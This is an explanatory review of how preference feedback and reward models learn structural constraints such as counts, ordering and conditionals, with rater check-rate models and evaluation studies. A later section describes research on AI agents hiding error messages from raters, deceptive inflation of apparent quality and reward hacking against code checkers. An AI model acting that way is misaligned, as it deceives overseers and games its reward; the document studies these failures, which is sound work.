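# Can preference feedback teach structural constraints that raters rarely check?

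## How comparisons become a training signal, and what raters may leave unchecked

Preference feedback trains AI systems on people's choices. A person sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. Developers then train a second model on thousands of these choices to predict what people will like. They use the method for text, images and sound, mainly because it captures qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as a helpful tone or a pleasing composition. Many requests also contain simpler requirements that a patient person could check exactly.

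A prompt might read, "Explain how to make cold-brew coffee. List exactly seven steps, in the order a person does them, and add a safety warning only if a step uses heat." One answer is a bare list of seven steps: grind the beans, put them in a jar, pour in cold water, stir, leave the jar in the fridge overnight, strain, serve. The other has a friendly opening line, a bold name for each step and a tip on the ratio of coffee to water. It also has eight steps, because it lists storing the leftovers as a separate step. Most people who want coffee would probably choose the second answer, and they would notice the extra step only if they counted.

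The prompt has three structural constraints, which are requirements on how an output is built. A counting constraint sets how many of something the output contains, an ordering constraint sets the order or arrangement of its parts, and a conditional constraint applies only if some condition holds. Cold brew needs no heat, so the output should omit the warning. To verify this, a rater has to check the steps for heat and then check that there is no warning.

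All three carry over to other media:

| Constraint | Text | Image | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | exactly seven steps | four candles on a cake | a bell that rings three times |
| Ordering | steps in the order a person does them | a dog to the left of a bicycle | a door slams, then a dog barks |
| Conditional | a warning only if a step uses heat | umbrellas only if the scene shows rain | thunder only if there is rain |

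A still image has no order in time, so the ordering constraint applies to how its parts are arranged. Audio does have a sequence, but to check it, a rater has to listen to the end and remember the order.

### From votes to scores

A rater who picks the friendlier answer expresses a holistic preference: a single judgement that one output is better than another, with no separate verdict on the count, the order or the warning. The dataset keeps the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. To get a score out of such records, researchers usually turn to the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. As Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every output has a hidden strength p, and a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives

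P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The chance that a response is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the response leads by one point, and 95% when it leads by three.

The reward model is the part that assigns the scores. Engineers usually build it from an existing language model by adding a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into one number. They then adjust it on the recorded choices to make this loss small:

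loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model scores the seven-step answer two points higher but the rater chose the eight-step one, the loss is 2.13, compared with 0.13 if the rater had chosen the seven-step one. Training then raises the score of the eight-step answer and lowers that of the other. The loss formula doesn't include the rater's reason, so the bold names, the tip, the friendly opening and the eighth step all get credit for the choice. Only other comparisons, in which these features don't all occur together, can separate their effects. There may be many such comparisons. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training method became standard around the launch of ChatGPT, used comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. But they help only if raters based some of their choices on the number of steps.

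Image generation uses the same formula and loss, with a picture in place of the answer. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that ordinary image pairs do not separate appearance from correctness. Two pictures for one prompt often differ in style, visible flaws and correctness at once, so a reward model can predict the raters' choices quite well from appearance alone.

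### From scores to a trained generator

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the generator produces n outputs for a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the generator. In a related method, rejection sampling, developers then fine-tune the generator on the selected outputs.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator directly, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The usual objective is

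maximise: expected reward − β × KL(trained generator, starting model).

The KL term measures how far the generator has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. With a small β, the generator can drift further to raise its score, including where the score is wrong.

A common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several outputs for one prompt with each other. For each output in the group,

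advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For example, eight cold-brew answers might each get a reward of 1 for having exactly seven steps and 0 otherwise. If only one answer has seven steps, its advantage is about +2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4, so a rare success has a large effect on training. If none has seven steps, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group provides no training signal about the number of steps.

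When a reward model does not distinguish between seven steps and eight, the remaining differences in reward within a group of answers come from tone and layout, and training reinforces those. Standard GRPO also assigns the same value to every word of an answer, so a penalty for an extra step applies to the whole answer rather than to that step alone.

### Checking a constraint directly

The alternative is to test the constraint itself, which a program called a code checker does exactly. In *IFHierBench*, Mao and Chen (2026) build their checkers from one-line tests. For a news brief with a headline and three bullet points, one test checks that the list has three items, another that the headline has at most 60 characters, and a third that no bullet exceeds 15 words. Each test applies only to its own part of the output and fails if that part is missing. Otherwise, a search of the whole text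 for a required word would pass an answer with the word in the wrong section. Many real requirements suit such tests. Mao and Chen cite a study of developers' prompts that found over 80% of output constraints were objectively verifiable.

For the cold-brew prompt, a program can easily count the numbered lines, but checking their order is harder. Code can confirm that a list is alphabetical, but checking that straining comes after steeping requires some knowledge of coffee. The conditional depends on whether any step uses heat, and a search for the word "boil" would wrongly match "do not boil the water". *The Compliance Gap* (2026) adds that an instruction about process, such as reading every file individually, leaves no trace in the finished text for a program to find.

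Developers can also use a code checker instead of a reward model to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) warn in *LIFT* that this may lead to reward hacking, in which a generator raises its score without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure.

A checklist, or rubric, can cover much of what code cannot check. It lists separate questions, usually specific to one prompt, such as whether there are exactly seven steps, whether every step comes after the steps it depends on, and whether the answer is free of warnings if no step uses heat. A judge model, which is a general language or vision-language model instructed to grade, answers each question, and the answers are combined into a score. In some training experiments, such checklists have outperformed reward models.

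Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, combine programs and a judge model in one test of language models. The programs check format, and the judge handles most of the open-ended items, such as keeping the persona of a tour guide. An answer passes only if it meets every item. Replacing one judge with another moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. They advise leaving format to programs and relying on judges more for rankings than for absolute scores.

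Checking an image requires another tool, because a program cannot read "four candles" directly from the pixels. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses an object detector, a vision model that draws a box around each object it recognises and names the object. The test has 553 short prompts in six groups: a single object, two objects, a number of objects, a colour, a relative position, and two objects in different colours. None of the groups contains a conditional. Counting prompts specify two, three or four objects, and the program compares that number with the number of boxes. For position, it compares the centres of the two boxes and requires a minimum distance between them. An image passes only if every element is right.

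GenEval's verdicts agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On counting, GenEval came 22 points closer to human judgement than CLIPScore, an older measure that gives a single score for how well a picture matches a text. GenEval's arithmetic is exact, but it depends on a detector that makes mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues had to set a much higher confidence threshold for counting because the detector kept reporting extra objects, and it still handles clip art and overlapping objects of the same type poorly.

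According to *EPIC* (2026), a paper on generating images with several specified objects, the GenEval test is also now substantially saturated. The language model GPT-5.5 regraded 227 of the paper's images that GenEval had marked incorrect, and it marked 190 of them correct.

### How often current models break constraints

Language models still often break structural constraints when several apply together. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve constraints at a time, drawn from 36 types, and checked each constraint with code. With eight constraints, the models met any given one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. The chance of meeting every constraint fell below 50% at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, and at three or fewer for twelve of the fifteen models.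 Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so they compound. A model with 90% reliability on each of eight constraints would satisfy all of them only 43% of the time. As constraints were added, compliance with structural and ordering constraints, such as sentence counts and alphabetical order, fell about twice as fast as compliance with vocabulary constraints. Some of the shortfall comes from the test conditions, since Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when given a larger output limit. But models also failed often in the other tests. The best of 14 models in the study by Xu and colleagues met every constraint on 48.4% of the code-checked tasks, none of which had more than three constraints, and the average was 25.1%. The best of the seven models that Mao and Chen tested scored just over 50% on nested constraints.

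Ordering instructions seem to give the best models less trouble when they concern the order of actions. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, as agents that run errands across simulated services such as email and calendars. The best pairing of model and agent software succeeded in 70.0% of attempts. On tasks with added instructions about how to do the work, 30.6% of failed attempts produced the required outcome but broke an instruction. That figure is a poor guide to everyday use because annotators kept adding instructions until a reference model failed. One category of instructions requires some actions to come before others, such as reading a meeting transcript before updating a spreadsheet. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest violation rate in this category, at 1.8%, and the category was not among the three that models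 violated most.

There is less evidence on conditionals. Vasileva leaves them to future work, and Mao and Chen, in their review of earlier tests, cite only one, ComplexBench, that builds such branching into its prompts. None of these results show that preference feedback is the cause, since the models went through many kinds of training and their makers have not published the full details.

### Where a constraint can get lost

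A constraint can be lost at any of four stages between the rater and the finished generator, so finding the cause of a failure means tracing the constraint through those stages. For example, the rater may never count the steps. The check rate is the share of comparisons in which the rater verifies a given constraint. When it is low, the labels contain little information about that constraint.

The label loses information even when the rater is careful. A rater who counts eight steps but still picks the friendlier answer leaves the same record as one who picks it without counting.

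The reward model may be unable to count or to recognize an arrangement. Or it may be able to do both but still score outputs on appearance, because appearance predicted raters' choices well enough.

The remaining source of failure is the generator, which can drift towards outputs that a flawed reward model overrates, or fail to produce any correct output for a sound reward to select. Vasileva tested a version of the second case by giving three models five attempts at each task and accepting any attempt that met every constraint, which amounts to best-of-n with a perfect selector. Even then, the models could handle only one or two more constraints. The gain was about two-fifths of what independent attempts would have produced, because a model that failed a task once tended to fail it again in the same way.

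## What a rarely checked constraint leaves in the labels

Suppose raters want exactly seven steps but count them in only one comparison out of twenty. A small model gives an idea of how much of that wish ends up in the labels. It is only an illustration: the numbers are invented, and real raters do not divide their attention so neatly. Two answers differ in whether they meet the constraint. With probability q, the check rate, the rater checks it and gives the compliant answer a bonus of w. Otherwise the rater goes by general appeal alone. The compliant answer's lead in appeal is g, which is negative if the other answer is more appealing. If both kinds of choice follow the Bradley–Terry formula, then

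P(compliant answer wins) = q·σ(g + w) + (1 − q)·σ(g).

Let w = 2 and g = 0, so a rater who counts cares a good deal about the result and the answers are equally appealing. If raters always count, the compliant answer wins 88% of the time. If they count in 5% of comparisons, it wins 51.9% of the time. A reward model can fit the votes in the second case with a score difference of about 0.08, compared with 2 in the first.

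A win rate of 51.9% is hard to tell from a coin toss. The usual formula for the number of pairs needed, at 5% significance and with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × (win rate − 0.5)²).

With these values of w and g, it comes to about 13.5 / q². The last column of the table assumes that only 2% of the pairs in a dataset differ in the constraint, since most prompts do not ask for seven items.

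| Check rate | Compliant answer wins | Implied weight | Pairs needed that differ only in the constraint | Size of dataset needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88.1% | 2.00 | 14 | 700 |
| 50% | 69.0% | 0.80 | 54 | 2,700 |
| 20% | 57.6% | 0.31 | 340 | 17,000 |
| 5% | 51.9% | 0.08 | 5,400 | 270,000 |
| 1% | 50.4% | 0.02 | 135,000 | 6.8 million |
| 0% | 50.0% | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

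Some well-known datasets have far fewer than 270,000 pairs. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyses 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers. About 31% were ties, which leaves roughly 40,000. If 2% of those involved a given constraint, about 800 pairs would be useful, enough to detect a check rate of 13% or more. If 2% of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts did too, about 660 would be useful, although raters ranked several answers to each prompt.

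Training gives the constraint some weight even if its effect on the labels is not statistically significant. With 800 pairs and a 5% check rate, the sampling error of that weight is about 0.07, nearly as large as the weight itself, so the weight would come out negative by chance about one time in seven.

The 2% is a guess and may be too low. A reward model built on a language model might treat "exactly seven steps" and "exactly three bullet points" as cases of one rule, that the output should contain exactly as many items as the prompt asks for. All counting prompts would then provide evidence for that rule. But real pairs differ in tone, layout and accuracy, which adds noise that the calculation leaves out.

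The number of pairs needed scales as 1/q², so raising the check rate q from 5% to 50% cuts it by a factor of 100. A careful comparison could therefore cost dozens of times as much as a quick one and still be the cheaper way to teach the constraint.

### Close calls and unnoticed differences

The labels don't show how often raters check the number of steps. A win rate of 51.9% is equally consistent with raters who care strongly about that number but seldom count and with raters who always count but hardly care.

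*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes this problem among users whom ChatGPT occasionally asks to choose between two responses. It models a user's chance of choosing the first response as 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), where p is the share of people who would prefer it and η is the user's attentiveness. When g = 0, this is the check-rate model with η in place of q. In the paper's example, a fully attentive user facing a 60% preference and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 facing a unanimous preference both choose the preferred response 60% of the time.

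Their solution is to pair a stronger language model with a weaker one and have experts label a few dozen comparisons to establish how often the stronger model should win. Users who choose it less often than that are probably picking at random, and developers can drop their votes. This should catch careless raters but would probably miss a conscientious one who reads both answers closely for tone and accuracy and never counts the steps.

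Xing separates comparisons that are hard because the outputs are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. The log-odds of a choice are η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value that the rater would find after careful thought, β measures attention, and η (unrelated to Cai and Li's) is a default lean, for instance towards a familiar format. Xing proves that vote shares alone cannot separate these three quantities without further assumptions. Xing also proves that when attention is low, the number of labels needed to tell which output is better grows at least as fast as 1/β². This matches the 1/q² pattern above and applies to every learning method, including those that do not use Bradley–Terry. Both proofs assume the log-odds formula, which Xing motivates with an economic theory of limited attention but does not derive from it.

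Economists who study consumer choice call a version of this attribute non-attendance, when people ignore one feature of the options. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) estimates that roughly 23% of its sample was insensitive to waiting time. It also reports that more restrictive statistical models often exaggerate non-attendance because they misclassify low sensitivity as non-attendance. An estimate of how often raters ignore a constraint could contain the same error.

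### A weak signal under optimisation

Even when raters rarely check the constraint, the compliant answer wins more often than its appeal alone would predict, as long as w and q are above zero. A reward model that can recognise the constraint and has enough data should therefore give compliance a small positive weight.

Whether a small weight is enough depends on what competes with it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the form of the best possible generator for the objective with a KL penalty: the new probability of an output is proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β), where β is now the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose β = 0.05 and the generator starts out equally likely to write seven steps or eight. If the two kinds of answer are otherwise equally appealing, nothing opposes the weight of 0.08, and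 it moves the odds from even to about 4.6 to 1 in favour of seven steps.

But if the eight-step answers score just 0.2 higher on appeal, the odds become about 12 to 1 against seven steps. With the full weight of 2, that lead would have made no practical difference. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that strong optimisation can turn a small gap in reward into a large shift in probability, so errors that look minor in the reward model can become serious in the generator.

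GRPO has a similar effect for a different reason: it divides each reward by the spread of rewards within the group. If four of eight answers have seven steps and all eight are equally appealing, those four get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1, however small the weight. If appeal varies across the group with a standard deviation of 0.5, a weight of 0.08 shifts an answer's advantage by only about 0.15, so most of the training signal comes from appeal.

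### When the signal points the wrong way

Eight-step answers may well look better, since an extra step can pass for extra care. Suppose they lead by 0.5 in appeal, so that g = −0.5. With a check rate of 5%, the seven-step answer wins only 40% of the time, and the check rate would have to reach 28% for it to win half of its comparisons. A reward model that can count steps can still separate the two effects if the data contain enough pairs in which appeal and the number of steps vary separately. It would attribute the losses to appeal and give the constraint a small positive weight. If the model cannot count, it can judge only by appearance and would tend to score the eight-step answers higher.

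Such data can look normal. Xing shows that a consistent bias towards some format can fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, so developers could not detect the problem by checking for a poor fit.

If a reward model is too limited, it can score one response above another even when every rater prefers the other. Halpern and colleagues explain this result, from Ge and others, for reward models that can only add up fixed features of an output, each multiplied by a learned weight. Such a model uses the same weights for all comparisons, so training may get a unanimous preference wrong in order to fit other comparisons that affect the loss more. This cannot happen when every response can have its own independent score.

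The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It applies most cleanly to a model with fixed features and a trainable last layer, whereas developers often train the whole network. Halpern and colleagues note that later work extended the result to richer reward models.

### Differences that are easier or harder to see

So far the check rate has been a single number, but it surely depends on the outputs. People can usually see at a glance whether a cake has three candles or four, but most would have to count to tell eleven from twelve. Suppose the check rate is 80% in the first case and 5% in the second. The correct picture then wins 80% of comparisons between three and four candles and 52% of those between eleven and twelve. Detecting the first preference takes about 21 pairs, while detecting the second takes about 5,400.

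The effect on a reward model depends on how it generalises. If it has one weight for "the right number of objects" and sees both kinds of pair equally often, it would settle on a weight of about 0.67. This is much higher than the raters' choices on large counts support, but closer to the 2 that a rater who counts would give. In effect, the model would apply what it learned from obvious errors to subtle ones. A more flexible reward model, given enough data, would fit each kind of pair separately. It would learn that wrong counts matter at three and hardly matter at twelve, which describes the votes accurately but is a poor guide to what the prompt asked for. Predicting raters' choices better could therefore make the reward worse in this respect.

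A single score per picture can cause trouble of its own when check rates vary. The reason comes from a theorem about voting.

### Pooling raters who check with raters who do not

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies preference learning with hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one example, and whether the rater counted would be another. The paper proves that, with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is an output's average probability of being preferred to the other outputs. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any output any score.

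Suppose a prompt asks for twelve candles, and three pictures show twelve, eleven and four. Raters prefer the twelve-candle picture to the eleven-candle one 51.9% of the time and to the four-candle one 65% of the time. They prefer the eleven-candle picture to the four-candle one 70% of the time, perhaps because more careful raters happened to see those pairs. In every pair, the majority chooses the picture closer to twelve. But the twelve-candle picture wins 58.5% of its comparisons on average and the eleven-candle one wins 59.0%, so the reward model ranks the eleven-candle picture first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible in general, and Xing constructs one caused only by uneven attention. The claim that rare checking merely weakens a preference therefore holds for one isolated constraint with one check rate. If check rates differ between pairs, a preference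 as weak as 51.9% is easily reversed.

Xing looked for signs of this in the Chatbot Arena votes. If one score per chatbot explained everything, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons (A against B, B against C, C against A) would add up to zero. After Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots remained. Scores could not explain 4.2% of the pattern in these votes, compared with the average of about 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. The excess is statistically significant but small. The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, where judging an answer probably takes more attention. Xing points out that combining votes from many people on many prompts can also produce nonzero sums, so the votes do not establish that attention is the cause.

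Mixtures of raters can also produce outputs that nobody wants. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) show in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that if a single rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and the training data can include any pair of outputs, then with enough data the reward model recovers that rater's preferences exactly. But when they simulate two people who rate coffee, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot, the model trained on their pooled votes settles on lukewarm coffee.

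They repeated this with a language model and sentence length, which is close to a structural constraint. One simulated rater preferred sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and another preferred 30 to 50. After training on 32,768 pairs labelled by a random mix of the two, the model wrote medium-length sentences far more often than either rater's own model did. When the labels came from one simulated rater who liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. A method for separating the two raters without knowing who had labelled which pair worked in the coffee example but failed with the language model.

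Rare checking usually produces a milder mixture of preferences than this. Raters who do not count the steps are indifferent to their number, so they dilute the preference for seven steps without opposing it. If they also prefer longer answers, the mixture comes to resemble the coffee case.

Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry raters does not in general follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The check-rate model shows why, because the weight implied by the votes changes with the difference in appeal between the two answers. At a check rate of 5%, that weight is 0.08 when the answers are equally appealing, 0.06 when the compliant answer is one point more appealing, and 0.11 when it is one point less appealing.

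They also prove that anonymous votes cannot reveal the average of people's rewards, which they aim to recover when people want different things. The average is a less suitable goal for a constraint that the user stated, because the verdict that matters is that of the raters who checked it. If 5% of raters count the steps and value the right number at 2, the average is only 0.1, because the raters who never counted are included as zeros even though they expressed no view about the number of steps. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists a related risk, that this kind of averaging smooths away rare but important preferences.

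Later work has mostly looked for extra information that would make up for the loss. Shirali and colleagues show that linking two votes by the same person allows a partial correction, and Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person are enough, under certain conditions, to identify the different types of voter. How much this would help with constraints depends on whether the same raters do the checking each time. If 5% of raters always count and the rest never do, the same person would choose the compliant answer twice in a row 27.6% of the time, compared with 26.9% if votes were independent. A large dataset could reveal this small difference. If every rater counts in a random 5% of comparisons, linking votes adds no information. Response times, which Halpern and colleagues also mention, might work better in that case, since counting takes time.

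Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a reward model that gives each output a range of scores, which is wide where raters' choices seem to depend on something hidden. They tested it on a dataset in which half the raters' choices were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on this mixture scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Using the low end of the range from one version of the new model reduced this to 13%. A constraint that raters check 5% of the time would probably widen the range much less than an even split between two goals.

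### Constraints that nobody checks

When q = 0, the compliant answer wins with probability σ(g) whatever the value of w, so the votes contain no information about the constraint. Votes from a rater who never counts the steps are much like votes from one who cannot see them.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse raters who see only part of what an AI system did. Unlike the work on pooled raters, they assume a single rater with fixed values. The rater forms a belief about the unseen part and chooses between outputs by the Bradley–Terry formula, using the value each would have if that belief were right. They prove that standard training with unlimited data then favours whatever looks best to the rater. In their main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads the log. The agent can hide error messages, and training rewards hiding them if the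 rater is not suspicious enough of a clean log.

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure. In deceptive inflation, the system makes the rater overestimate its work more than an ideal system would, and scores higher as a result. In overjustification, it makes the rater underestimate its work less than an ideal system would, but lowers the real quality of the work, for example by filling the log with details that the rater would rather not read. If what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, then a system that is optimal for the rater's votes but not in reality must show at least one of these failures, compared with an ideal system that the votes would not have selected. The theorem does not give the size of the effect. With the cold-brew prompt, deceptive inflation might be an opening line that advertises "seven easy steps" above a list of eight.

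They also consider the case where developers know exactly what the rater believes. Even then, some differences in value may have no effect on any choice. A rater who always assumes that both answers have seven steps would vote the same way whether a correct count was worth 2 points or 200. A learner that took the rater's beliefs into account found the best behaviour in three of four small simulations, while standard training found it in none.

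A follow-up paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), allows for raters who can see everything but still get a feature wrong, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct. This is closer to the case of an uncounted list, where all eight steps are in plain view. Lang and Forré assume that an output's value is a sum over its features, and that the rater applies the same values to the features they believe are present. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs across all the outputs shown vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

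Under that condition, obvious errors would be enough to establish how much raters value a correct count. A rater who sees two steps where the prompt asked for seven knows that the number is wrong, and the vote reflects how much that matters to them. The system could then apply the same value to the eight-step answer, whose error the rater missed. However, developers would need a good model of what the rater believed in each case, and Lang and Forré offer only an untested proposal for building one from large pretrained models.

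## What people notice when they compare outputs

A rater who prefers the eight-step answer to the seven-step one may not have checked the number of steps, may have miscounted, or may have noticed the extra step but cared more about something else, such as the tip on the ratio of coffee to water. All three cases produce the same vote but need different remedies. A rater who didn't check needs a reminder, and one who miscounted needs a tool, such as a program that counts lines. A rater who noticed the extra step and accepted it needs somewhere to record the violation separately from the choice.

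Researchers can partly separate these explanations by collecting both an overall verdict and answers to questions about particular faults for the same outputs. Several studies have done this, but none directly measures how often raters check counts, order or conditions.

### An overall score and ten kinds of fault

The closest comparison for text is an older study, made with language models that are now far out of date. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them written by four models and the rest taken from human-written references. Crowdworkers saw two outputs at a time. One group scored each output from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group answered yes or no to whether each output had any of ten faults:

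- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- exceeding a chatbot's scope, for example by acting as if it were a person
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- formatting, meaning a failure to meet format or length requirements in the prompt
- irrelevant content
- factual error
- inconsistency, meaning that the output misrepresents information from the request
- self-contradiction

An extra step in the cold-brew answer would probably count as a formatting fault.

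Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the faults. A fault's weight is the expected drop in score when it is present, and the method sets very small weights to zero. Six of the ten faults had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The faults with zero weight were the rarest. Formatting was probably among the six, since it affected about 23 of the 900 outputs, more than refusal did. But 23 cases allow only a rough estimate of its weight, and they include all kinds of format and length errors.

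A small weight could mean that raters missed the fault or that they did not mind it. Another result suggests that they missed some faults. The people who checked for faults also gave overall scores, and their scores correlated more strongly with almost every fault than the scores of people who had not seen the list. If raters had already noticed the faults but cared more about other things, being asked about them should have made little difference. But being asked may also have suggested to people that these faults ought to matter.

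The ranking of the models also changed slightly. Raters without the list gave the highest average score to Falcon 40B, 3.79 against 3.76 for MPT 30B, even though Falcon had the most formatting faults. Raters who had gone through the list put MPT ahead, 3.77 to 3.66. The gaps are small, and the two sets of scores came from different groups of people.

### Asking about a fault does not guarantee that people find it

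In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers checked the outputs for seven of the faults, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them themselves. The table shows the percentage of outputs in which each group reported a fault.

| Fault | Cautious wording: crowd / researchers | Normal wording: crowd / researchers | Assertive wording: crowd / researchers |
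|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 7.1 / 12.5 | 4.3 / 20.3 | 2.2 / 24.6 |
| Inconsistency | 8.5 / 14.6 | 5.0 / 15.2 | 2.6 / 19.3 |
| Repetition | 2.3 / 4.2 | 3.2 / 5.1 | 1.2 / 10.5 |
| Formatting | 9.0 / 4.2 | 3.2 / 0.0 | 2.0 / 0.0 |

When outputs were worded assertively, crowd raters reported fewer factual errors, while the researchers found more. Assertive outputs also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, so training on such scores could favour a style that makes errors harder to spot.

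Repetition is the most relevant comparison after formatting. The question mentioned repeated list items, and a rater needs no outside knowledge to answer it. Even so, the crowd reported repetition in 1.2% of assertive outputs, while the researchers reported it in 10.5%. The crowd figures combine several workers' answers, so individual workers may have caught more.

The crowd reported more formatting faults than the researchers did, and neither assertive nor complex wording had a significant effect. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers found almost no formatting faults, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well people detect real ones.

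Some workers may not have checked carefully even when asked to. The job paid £0.60 per pair, and median earnings were above £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. Workers answered seven questions about each of the two outputs, so they typically spent about twelve seconds per answer, including the time to read the text and look up facts.

In the check-rate model, q is therefore the share of comparisons in which the rater checks and gets the answer right. If raters check half the time and are right in half of those checks, q is 25%, and developers need four times as many pairs as they would if raters always checked and counted correctly.

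A rater's general impression of an output can also affect their answers to specific questions about it. As an attention test, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a model output written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also judged it less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither depends on the prompt. They did not mark it down for formatting. Conversely, a friendly, well-presented answer might get higher ratings on a checklist than it deserves.

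### What preference datasets reward

More recent work often starts from recorded choices and looks for features of the outputs that predict them. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) did this for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot answers. The features with the largest positive weights were educational content and clear, distinct sections. In SHP, a dataset based on Reddit votes, longer and more detailed answers did better.

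People don't seem to choose an answer just because it is longer or tidier. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that features such as length and refusal had only weak effects on their own in HH-RLHF, though combinations of them mattered. The ten language models they tested also had trouble predicting the choices from the text, all scoring below 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

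Raters may prefer answers with clear sections without preferring the right number of sections. They can see the sections in the answer alone, but the right number depends on the prompt. An analysis that pools all prompts could easily miss a preference for correct counts, because the same list of seven is right for one request and wrong for another. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that might detect such a preference. The method looks for features that raters favour or disfavour within particular groups of prompts or responses, and keeps only effects that have the same direction in both halves of the data.

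These methods find features that correlate with people's choices but may not be the reasons for them. The same applies to *What's in My Human Feedback?*, which learns the features that distinguish two responses and estimates how each one shifts the choice. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) provides reasons for more than 18,000 comparisons, but GPT-4o generated them after being given both answers and the user's choice. Its explanation could easily include a correct count even if the user never counted.

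### Four ways to ask about a picture

*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead varied the question, using four rating methods. Forty people judged pictures from four image generators for about 2,000 prompts. Half the prompts came from existing datasets, and the researchers created the other half to test particular skills, such as counting. With all four methods, raters judged how well the picture matched the prompt, so even the side-by-side choice was narrower than an ordinary preference.

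The table gives the range of agreement between raters across the four generators or, for side-by-side choices, across the six pairs of generators. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Method | What the rater does | Agreement, existing prompts | Agreement, skill prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | scores the match from 1 to 5 | 0.36–0.78 | 0.56–0.59 |
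| Word marking | marks each word of the prompt that the picture gets wrong | 0.66–0.82 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Yes/no questions | answers questions that a language model wrote from the prompt | 0.57–0.72 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Side by side | picks the picture that matches better | 0.39–0.54 | 0.49–0.60 |

Raters agreed more when they judged the parts of a prompt separately. Part of the gap in agreement may come from the task, since two pictures can match a prompt almost equally well.

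Itemised judgements need not take much longer. Wiles and colleagues report that word marking took about 30 seconds more per picture than the Likert scale, the only time difference they give. Across all four methods, raters spent 2,675 hours on about 108,000 answers, or roughly 89 seconds per answer. An extra half-minute is worthwhile if it makes raters check a constraint much more often.

The rating method also changed which generator ranked higher. On the existing prompts, word marking and the Likert scale ranked the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 above Imagen, while yes/no questions and side-by-side choices ranked Imagen first. Uncertainty may explain part of this reversal, because in word marking 44% of ratings for Imagen were "unsure", compared with 13% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. When Wiles and colleagues kept only the prompts on which raters mostly agreed, word marking and yes/no questions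 always gave the same ranking. Results for individual pictures were less consistent even on these prompts, with the separate ratings predicting the side-by-side winner only about 71% of the time.

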